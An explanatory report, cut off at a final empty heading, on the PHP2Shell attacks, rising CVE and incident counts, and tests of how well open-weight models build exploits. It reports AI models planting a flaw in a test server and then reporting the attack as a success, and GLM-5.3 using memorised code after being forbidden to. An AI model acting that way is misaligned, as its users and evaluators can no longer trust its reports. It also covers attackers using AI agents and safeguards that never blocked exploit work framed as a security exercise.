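Two early reports of successful attacks did not hold up. Sophos announced a successful attack, then said on 22 October that it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government body to the PHP flaws. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) carried the claim that the intruders had reached password data there and had shown signs of using AI agents. On 25 October Unit 42 said it could not confirm that they had got in through PHP. It withdrew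 the link to PHP but did not deny the break-in.

The dozens of experts who spoke to Greig for the 23 October article knew of no successful attack, but their information was already out of date or would be within a day.

### The attacks on Palo Alto Networks firewalls

A firewall filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Administrators control Palo Alto Networks' firewalls through a web page, called the management interface, that runs on PHP. On 22 October, *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the flaws affected every version of the firewalls' software and that no fix was available.

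Customers had to wait for Palo Alto Networks to release its own fix because they could not install PHP's. Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026) reports that by 26 October the company had repaired only some versions and planned to finish by the 30th. In the meantime, customers' main protection was to block access to the management interface from the internet. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that on 28 October the company warned that attackers were using the flaws against interfaces left exposed.

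Dream, an Israeli security company, had by then recovered files from an attacker who attacked firewalls of this kind. The attacker started with about 19,000 exposed firewalls worldwide and narrowed them down to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker gained full control of 25 of these, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October.

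The PHP flaws alone gave the attacker only limited control, as expected from Foster's explanation. The attacker therefore combined them with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May.

Dream did not name the firewall's maker. The Hacker News inferred a connection to Palo Alto Networks from the timing of the company's warning and from the fact that other firewall companies had reported no attacks. The connection is now fairly secure, because *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) had named the company by 30 October, and the company later fixed Fragnesia too.

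#### What happened to the victims

Nobody has publicly named a victim in these accounts. Three of the machines belonged to an environment affiliated with the US government, but Dream did not say which part of the government or what the affiliation was. CISA declined to comment.

The counts also differ slightly. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Greig (2026) gives 24 firewalls instead of 25 servers, and two government-affiliated firewalls as well as three government-affiliated servers. One extra government server that was not a firewall would explain both differences, though neither account includes this explanation.

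On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only left a way back in. The other two were the government-affiliated ones. One crashed and never came back online, and the attacker returned to the other repeatedly. Dream found evidence that the attacker had taken login credentials and a list of the organisation's users, and thought the attacker probably still had access to the organisation's internal network. Dream could not establish the full extent of the damage.

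Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group based on the tools, the choice of AI models and the language in the files. Tools and models are weak evidence of nationality, since people anywhere can use them. Hutchins thought the report described a Chinese group already known for attacking firewalls and similar devices, which gives the attribution some independent support.

#### The attacker's AI tools

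Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, installed on the attacker's systems. It also found an AI-based attack platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi. The comments and consistent style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that an AI model had helped write them.

This is better evidence of AI use than exists for most of the month's attacks because it comes from the attacker's own files, but it doesn't show how much the models contributed. An installed program may have written the exploit, tidied up a few scripts or done very little. Writing style is even weaker evidence because so many programmers now work with AI.

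The mix of models matters to the argument over open-weight models because Claude is closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish models that anyone can download. Neither The Hacker News nor Greig establishes which model did what, or whether the attacker ran private copies of the Chinese models, so the case can't show that the attacker needed an open-weight model.

AI also helped defenders. The Internet Archive saw attacks soon after the flaws became public. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the staff had used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP and had run simulated attacks with models on their own machines.

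### Did AI find the flaws before attackers did?

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaw before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with this, since Calif reported its exploit on 11 August, 67 days before the attempt Amazon recorded.

But "to its knowledge" doesn't rule out attacks that went undetected. A spy agency with a private exploit for PHP would have used it sparingly, against important targets, and avoided anything that might be a decoy, so decoys would be a poor way to detect it. Private exploits for a similar PHP flaw existed after 2004, so the possibility isn't far-fetched, although nobody has produced evidence of one here.

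The statement also leaves out the PHP developer who had noticed the memory flaw in 2024.

#### Where the October attempts came from

The attempt of 17 October is the hardest to explain, because it came two days before even Lorenc's date for the first leaks. There are at least three possibilities:

- Somebody who knew about the flaws under embargo told an outsider. The White House and Chainguard had both learned of them only the day before.
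- An attacker found the flaw independently, as Chainguard says it did once it had a hint.
- Somebody in the embargo group was testing an exploit or a defence and reached one of Amazon's decoys.

A single request of unknown origin can't settle which is right, and the attempt should stay unassigned.

Later activity is easier to explain, because the leak is enough to account for the requests that OffSeq and GreyNoise received before the fix. Some of the senders could still have known about the flaws independently.

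The firewall attacks came two to three days after the fix. Dream wrote that the exploit "appears to have been independently developed", meaning that the attacker had not copied a public exploit. This does not imply that the attacker discovered the flaws without help, because a skilled group could have built the exploit from the published fix.

### The case that the danger was exaggerated

Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, made the best-known sceptical argument on the day of the release. Taylor accepted that the flaw was real and important but denied that it was easy to exploit. People had published thousands of supposed exploits, and Taylor said none of those in circulation worked on an ordinary copy of PHP.

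Taylor blamed AI models. Many of the exploits worked only if the server already had another serious flaw. In some cases the model had added that flaw to the test server itself, then reported that the attack had succeeded, and people who could not judge the result believed it. Taylor also noticed that many of these people had made the same strange assumption, and concluded that they had all left the decision to similar models.

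According to Silcock, the video maker LiveOverflow said that models make it very easy to produce "exploit slop". But Silcock thinks models are very good at turning a vague description of a flaw into a real exploit.

Taylor also compared the PHP flaws with earlier ones such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, which attackers were using almost as soon as they became public, without help from language models. Ten hours after the PHP flaws became public, no working exploit had appeared, even though much of the software world was looking at them. A member of the PHP team had reportedly predicted that exploits would start to appear 15 minutes after the fix.

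#### Where the criticism holds

Taylor was largely right about the public exploits and ordinary web servers. Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck told Greig two days later that many of the exploits in use were "garbage and nonfunctional". A major obstacle was address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard defence that randomises where a program keeps things in memory, so an exploit that relies on finding something in a particular place will usually fail.

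The criticism does not apply to the best private exploits. Calif had reliable exploits for both common server set-ups in August. McIntyre's team developed a way past ASLR, which McIntyre called "far from trivial". Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, said worked on standard production servers with their normal defences on. The results from these specialist companies show that ordinary servers were vulnerable to people with enough skill.

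The confirmed attacks fall between these two groups. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys and had evidence linking each to the request that caused it. Karimi had configured the decoys to favour attackers, so the result proves that outsiders had working exploits, but not that those exploits would work on a typical website. The successful attacks GreyNoise recorded were also on decoys. The firewalls were real targets, but unlike ordinary websites they were nearly identical, so the attacker could build one exploit and use it on many of them.

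That difference probably explains why the expected wave of website hacks did not come. Arghire reported that by 30 October no WordPress site was known to have been hacked, although more than 22 million exposed PHP installations were still potentially affected. Calif had demonstrated an exploit against WordPress in August, so such attacks were possible. The attackers trying to break into these sites either did not have an exploit as good as Calif's or had not been seen using one.

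The prediction of 15 minutes was badly wrong, but the firewall attacks still began within days.

### The flaws fixed in November

Two days after the October release, another PHP flaw, CVE-2026-115560, became public without a fix. It could also lead to remote code execution. The flaw affects how PHP tracks upload progress, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. A late-October Security NEXT headline, apparently about the same flaw, said it affected only limited set-ups and PHP would fix it in the next regular update.

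PHP released that update on 19 November, 27 days after the disclosure. The wait was defensible if few servers were at risk, because another emergency release would have forced every administrator to update again within days. But in coordinated disclosure, the fix usually comes before the announcement. Here, attackers knew about the flaw for almost four weeks before users could install a fix, at a time when many people were already searching PHP for flaws to exploit.

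The update included versions 8.5.13, 8.4.28 and 8.3.37, as PHP's *News Archive* (2026) records. It fixed the seven critical flaws described earlier, including the one left by the incomplete repair of CVE-2026-109619. Administrators who installed the October fix on the first day had therefore remained partly vulnerable for 29 days.

Palo Alto Networks' customers waited longer for a complete fix. CISA had told federal agencies to fix Fragnesia by 31 October, but the company released its patch only in late November, as *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reported on the 25th. Customers who had installed the PHP fix were already protected from the first step of the attack. Neither patch removed anything the attacker had left on firewalls entered in October, so the affected customers also had to find and remove it themselves.

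## What vulnerability counts and incident surveys show

The attacks on PHP servers involved one pair of flaws, so they can't show whether hacking as a whole increased in October. Broader figures come from public databases, which count disclosed flaws, and from security companies and governments, which count the break-ins that victims report. Both counts rose steeply in 2026, but it is harder to tell how much of either rise was due to AI.

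### How many flaws people published

By 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German article that draws on reporting by The Register. CVE.ICU, a public tracker, had 97,664 the next morning, already more than double its total of 48,150 for all of 2025.

Forecasters had expected far fewer CVEs in 2026. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) used data up to the end of April to project 65,632 for the year, 50% above an earlier forecast by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. In late September CISA was citing a projection of 96,000 by the end of December, and the actual total passed that in mid-November.

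| Period | CVEs per month | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | About 4,000 | Average, from CVE.ICU's total |
| January 2026 | 5,045 | Google's count |
| August 2026 | 10,740 | Google's count |
| September to mid-November 2026 | About 16,000 | Difference between two trackers' totals |

Google's counts come from Greig (2026), in *Google*. The last row is an estimate. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, recorded 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year. Subtracting these from CVE.ICU's 97,664 leaves almost 40,000 for the next ten and a half weeks. The two trackers may count differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that publication sped up again in the autumn.

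AI is probably the main reason for the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", though that is one company's judgement. VulnCheck credited Anthropic, which runs the best-known AI programme, with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Most of the AI-assisted finds must therefore have come from many smaller efforts.

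Some of the rise came from changes in record-keeping. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, and jgamblin noted in the spring that GitHub was filling in records for older flaws in its security advisory database. Poleg, in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, warns that a CVE count measures reporting activity, not how insecure software is.

Microsoft's record July release, which fixed more than 600 vulnerabilities, is ambiguous in the same way. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative told Axios that "the bug apocalypse has fully descended upon us", although Microsoft had just fixed all of the flaws being counted. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, objects to counting the fixes in an update at all, because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

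Many of the new reports concern minor flaws. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, more than 90% of the reports in recent years described flaws below "high" severity. On 26 October the project began taking reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help fix them.

But disclosures of serious flaws have also increased. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Claude Mythos.

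### How more disclosures can mean fewer flaws in use

In an invented example, a program contains several hundred undiscovered flaws. In the first year, researchers find and publish 20 of them. Attackers use 10 flaws that year. They found six of these before anyone else did. They learned about the other four from published fixes and attacked machines whose owners had not yet installed those fixes.

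In the second year, the researchers use AI models and publish 200 flaws. These include most of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first, so attackers find only two before the researchers do. What happens next depends on how quickly owners install the fixes.

| | First year | Second year, owners patch faster | Second year, owners patch as slowly as before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
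| Flaws published | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws attackers found first | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Published flaws attackers used | 4 | 3 | 40 |
| **Total flaws in use** | **10** | **5** | **42** |

The number of published flaws can rise tenfold whether the number that attackers exploit rises or falls, so the published count alone cannot show which has happened. If owners patch faster, the number exploited halves. If they patch as slowly as before, attackers exploit one published flaw in five, and the number exploited quadruples.

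### Flaws that attackers are known to use

Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

Other catalogues give very different totals because their standards of evidence differ. VulnCheck had 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, had 674 for the first eight months. CISA's catalogue, the strictest of these lists, gained 30 entries in August, according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026). It averaged 18.9 new entries a month over three years and peaked at 32 in March 2025, long before the surge in AI-assisted reports. Flaws are added to such lists once an attack is confirmed, which may be well after the attacks began.

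VulnCheck calculates that attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws and that this share has stayed steady. If so, the number of flaws attackers use has roughly doubled, as has the number published. But Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the first number by the second, because the rules on who may issue a CVE number affect only the count of published flaws.

Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that are already public, as in the slow-patching column of the invented example. It cites a flaw in BeyondTrust software. An AI research agent working on its own found the flaw for defenders, but the announcement also helped attackers find it. One group was using it within four days of the disclosure, and five more were using it by the seventh day.

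VulnCheck's figures on speed support this. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. That is still longer than the 43 days companies typically took to patch a critical flaw in 2025. But in the dangerous cases, attacks come much sooner than the median. CrowdStrike found that when a working demonstration of an exploit was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

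CISA had already changed its rules for US federal agencies in June to deal with the larger numbers. The deadline for a fix now depends on whether the machine can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, thinks that even known use is becoming a poor signal to wait for, because defenders of widely used, internet-facing products have less and less time to act once a flaw is known to be in use.

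### The Reuters survey of 16 companies

On 30 November Reuters published the first international account of the rise in break-ins in October. It surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance companies in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Most reported large increases, many between 30% and 100%. The figures below come from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which reprints the Reuters text.

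| Company | What it counted | Change in October | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold increase (blog post of 23 November) | Not stated |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than doubled | Its 2026 average |
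| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | Same period of 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds | October 2025 or another comparable period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | Same period of 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, but severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | Same period of 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, but billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
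| Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |

SentinelOne said it had never handled so many incidents or received so many requests in one month. Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft also described increases but gave no figures.

#### Why the percentages can't be averaged

The companies counted different things. One break-in can lead to several calls for help, one formal case and hundreds of hours of work, and some calls may be false alarms. Sophos's incident count did not change, but its hours rose by 23%, so it could truthfully have reported either result.

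Their baselines differ as well. Cisco compared October with an average for 2026, which includes the summer, when ransomware gangs tend to be less active. Some of its increase could therefore be seasonal. A comparison with the previous October avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether the increase was sudden or gradual. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said his company's 41% came from "a year-long climb in volume".

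Request figures can also count the same victim more than once. A victim that Sygnia turned away would have called somebody else, and might appear in the figures of three or four companies. Case counts, however, can understate demand, because a company with no free staff can't take on more cases even if demand keeps rising.

These companies sell protection from hackers, and alarming figures help them sell it. The more modest reports from Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress are particularly useful because those companies had the same incentive to report a surge.

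Eleven of the 13 companies in the table reported more incidents or requests, and the other two reported no fall. This agreement on direction is better evidence than any of the percentages. October was probably a much busier month than usual for most of the industry, but it is less certain that it was more damaging. Beek said that minor intrusions were rising sharply while severe ones were not, and doubted that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

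The survey also provides little evidence about the cause. Reuters cites experts who say freely available AI agents have made hackers much more effective, but it does not report how many of the October incidents involved AI. Two weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) concluded that the available reports "do not show that AI explains the broader incident-response workload".

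### What governments reported

Official statements from Britain, Japan and the United States all describe a rise in the autumn, but they use different measures and make different claims about AI.

On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. At the time, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of disclosed flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

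The NCSC makes the most direct link to AI of the three governments. It says that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out many steps of a break-in. Security testers built these programs to check their clients' defences. They are faster, more thorough and cheaper to run than people working without them, but for now they are also easy to detect. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

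The agency gave no number, and its statement covers only AI-assisted attacks. Those could increase while the total stayed the same if existing criminals changed their tools. Some increase since September was almost inevitable, because ARTEX, the program the NCSC considered most prominent, had been released only in July.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October. It had received 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate in early October was about five times as high. The commission had received 1,256 in the previous fiscal year.

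This is the best official count, because companies must file a report within three to five days of discovering a breach. It leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number was probably higher. However, a single attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to report a breach, so there can be more reports than attacks. Of the 830 incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people and four affected more than 10 million.

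The count stopped on 16 October, five days before PHP published its fixes, so the rush to exploit PHP's flaws after the fixes came out can't have caused Japan's surge. Some of the break-ins may even have happened before October, since companies report a breach when they discover it.

The evidence linking these breaches to AI is weak. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of them "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but does not identify who thinks so or give a number.

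On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. The notice called them "SI-enabled" because a presidential order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The term therefore does not indicate how capable the attackers' models were.

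The FBI described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). People still choose the targets and supervise the programs, and the FBI's notice names no victims and gives no count of incidents (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither statement can show how much hacking increased, but CISA's is based on cases it worked on.

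Such attacks began before October. An FBI alert of 13 November dated the malicious use of ARTEX to August or earlier, and CrowdStrike identified four groups whose AI agents had chosen and run commands between May and August. ARTEX's developers or host removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies remained. A later search found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

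Mark's list, which gave about 140 victims, also needs correcting in light of CrowdStrike's report on the Chinese campaign of 17 to 27 October. According to EconoTimes, CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers at nine of the 200-plus organisations they targeted, but did not establish a link to Chinese intelligence.

### The strain on incident responders

Incident responders investigate break-ins, remove intruders and help victims recover. On 29 October, the day of the Binance theft, Sygnia had no responders available. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims that day as it had between January and June. Executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll told NBC News in early November that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away.

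The number of attacks was only one cause. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, said that investigations one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20. At that rate, 20 consultants can work on one to four such cases at a time instead of 20. This would overwhelm a company even if its number of cases stayed flat.

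The PHP disclosures created a lot of work at organisations that nobody had attacked. Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin said that her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work, to find those that threatened its customers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, lost sleep that week although Ivanti was barely exposed to the flaws. GuidePoint's Justin Timothy was already swamped with unrelated work as ransomware gangs returned from their summer lull.

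Organisations that pay a responder in advance, on a retainer, may get help first. The insurance broker Marsh warned that others may have to wait until a responder is free, and that those on an insurer's approved list have not necessarily reserved time for its clients. Smaller organisations are presumably less likely to have a retainer, so a shortage would hurt them most. The same number of break-ins may also cost more when responders are busy, because an intruder who stays in a network for an extra week can do more damage.

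According to Segal, criminals also had a backlog. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return "when we have capacity".

### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, technical failures hit large organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. After the events of October, many people suspected hackers.

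The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Skinner mentions one exception among the federal agencies affected that month, the Department of Agriculture, which reported a cybersecurity incident.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. Administrators have less time to catch a faulty fix when hundreds arrive at once and attackers may exploit the flaws within days.

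## Tests of whether open-weight models can find and use flaws

Investigators of the October break-ins could seldom tell how much a model had contributed, even when they had the attacker's own files, as Dream did. In a test, researchers choose the model, decide how much help it gets, and record the cost and the failures. Tests are less realistic, though, because usually nobody is defending the target.

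Most of the autumn's tests used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) repeats the company's count and adds that the model did worse than Western ones on some other security and coding tests.

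### Epoch AI's Firefox study

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in Firefox, Mozilla's browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla adds security fixes to the public source code before it releases the version that contains them. It labels these fixes as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Anyone who recognises one of them learns of a flaw that users can't yet patch.

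Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave the model the browser, some simple tools and the information public on the day of release. After one opening instruction, the model chose the flaws itself and worked without further help. Its goal was to build a web page that could copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

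GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each successful attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing.

That price excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment, and the six successes account for only about 6% of that. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of the preparation, though presumably not for keeping later information away from the model.

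The six successes are also not fully independent, because the versions come in three pairs, such as 158.0 and 158.0.1, that probably share nearly all their code. In the most recent versions, the public fixes led the model only to limited control of the browser. To get past Firefox's other defences, the model also had to use a second flaw that nobody had published. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt.

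The second flaw makes the result more worrying in one way, because the model found something new in a browser that experts had searched for years. Hiding the fixes would not have protected against that. But the flaw also meant Mozilla could block these attacks by repairing a single bug. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, two days before Epoch published its study. Epoch thinks the repair makes similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but it is not known whether they would still work.

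The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after Epoch spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. The failure does show that the $1,000 cost of attacking certain versions of Firefox can't be generalized to other browsers.

Neither Z.ai, on its own service, nor any of the other companies through which Epoch used GLM-5.3 blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but an attacker could tell the same lie. These companies could in principle have watched for misuse, as the developer of a closed model can, so publishing the weights was not the only reason safeguards were missing.

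Epoch advises software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly. Cornelißen writes that Epoch worries more about home routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

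Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, which came out in June 2026.

On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. On the main range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. In a July assessment, the US government's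 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch combined different tests into its own index, so the two results can't show whether the gap widened over the summer.

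Open-weight models that are only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

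GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 had a month earlier. On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute (separate from the British one) reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It then tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws and published the results below on 30 October, which appear in 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

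| Model | Weights | Average score, out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

The first attempt at this test had produced the opposite ranking, with GLM-5.3 scoring 0.61 and GLM-5.2 scoring 2.80. The institute found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. After the institute changed three settings at once in the software that connects the model to the test, GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold. A low score can therefore reflect a badly set up test instead of a weak model, and attackers can keep trying other setups.

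Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because the institute did not retest it with the new settings. It was also not the strongest closed model available. GLM-5.3 ran arbitrary code using seven of the 41 flaws, well short of the 20 the best closed models averaged in July, although the two tests differed in their details.

The Japanese test cost about $17 per flaw, a sixtieth of what Epoch paid for each Firefox attack, but its tasks were much narrower. Each one involved a known flaw in V8, which the institute ran without the rest of the browser or the defences that normally contain it.

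### The problem of memory

Another difficulty is that a model may have read about known flaws in training. The security company Irregular looked at this in tests where researchers had added flaws to open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the memory supplied an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the use of remembered code, but the model repeatedly used it anyway. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory.

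A model that has memorized the clean version of a program can more easily spot a flaw added later, but this helps much less with finding a mistake that was in the program all along, like the ones in PHP. Tests that use added flaws therefore probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do against real software.

Epoch's study is stronger on this point. It covered Firefox versions released after GLM-5.3's weights were public, so their fixes were almost certainly not in the model's training data. Nobody had published the second flaw, so the model could not have obtained a description of it anywhere.

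### Whether GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos

A few weeks before the October essay, Lambert wrote that "by all measures" GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Claude Mythos. Some of the best support for this comes from Anthropic, which made Mythos. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos because both were good at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic has an interest in warning about models released without its kind of safeguards, but it gains little from telling customers that a cheaper rival is catching up.

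Saying the two models are similar is a weaker claim than saying they are equal, however. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that in tests earlier in the year, Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches and eight more from 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch has not tested open-weight models on closed-source software. The Firefox results can't be used to rank the models either, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Epoch counted versions of the browser, and the exploits had different goals.

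Irregular's main test is some evidence against the "all measures" claim. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and still trailed the leading models, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Epoch's gap of six to seven months could support either side, depending on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open-weight model with the closed models of six to seven months ago. Six to seven months before their newsletter of 23 October is late March to late April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos on 7 April. Six to seven months before the announcement of GLM-5.3 in August is January or February, before Mythos was public.

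GLM-5.3 and Mythos can probably do the same kind of work, and that part of Lambert's claim matters most for attacks through the patch gap. The tests do not fully support his wording "by all measures".

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

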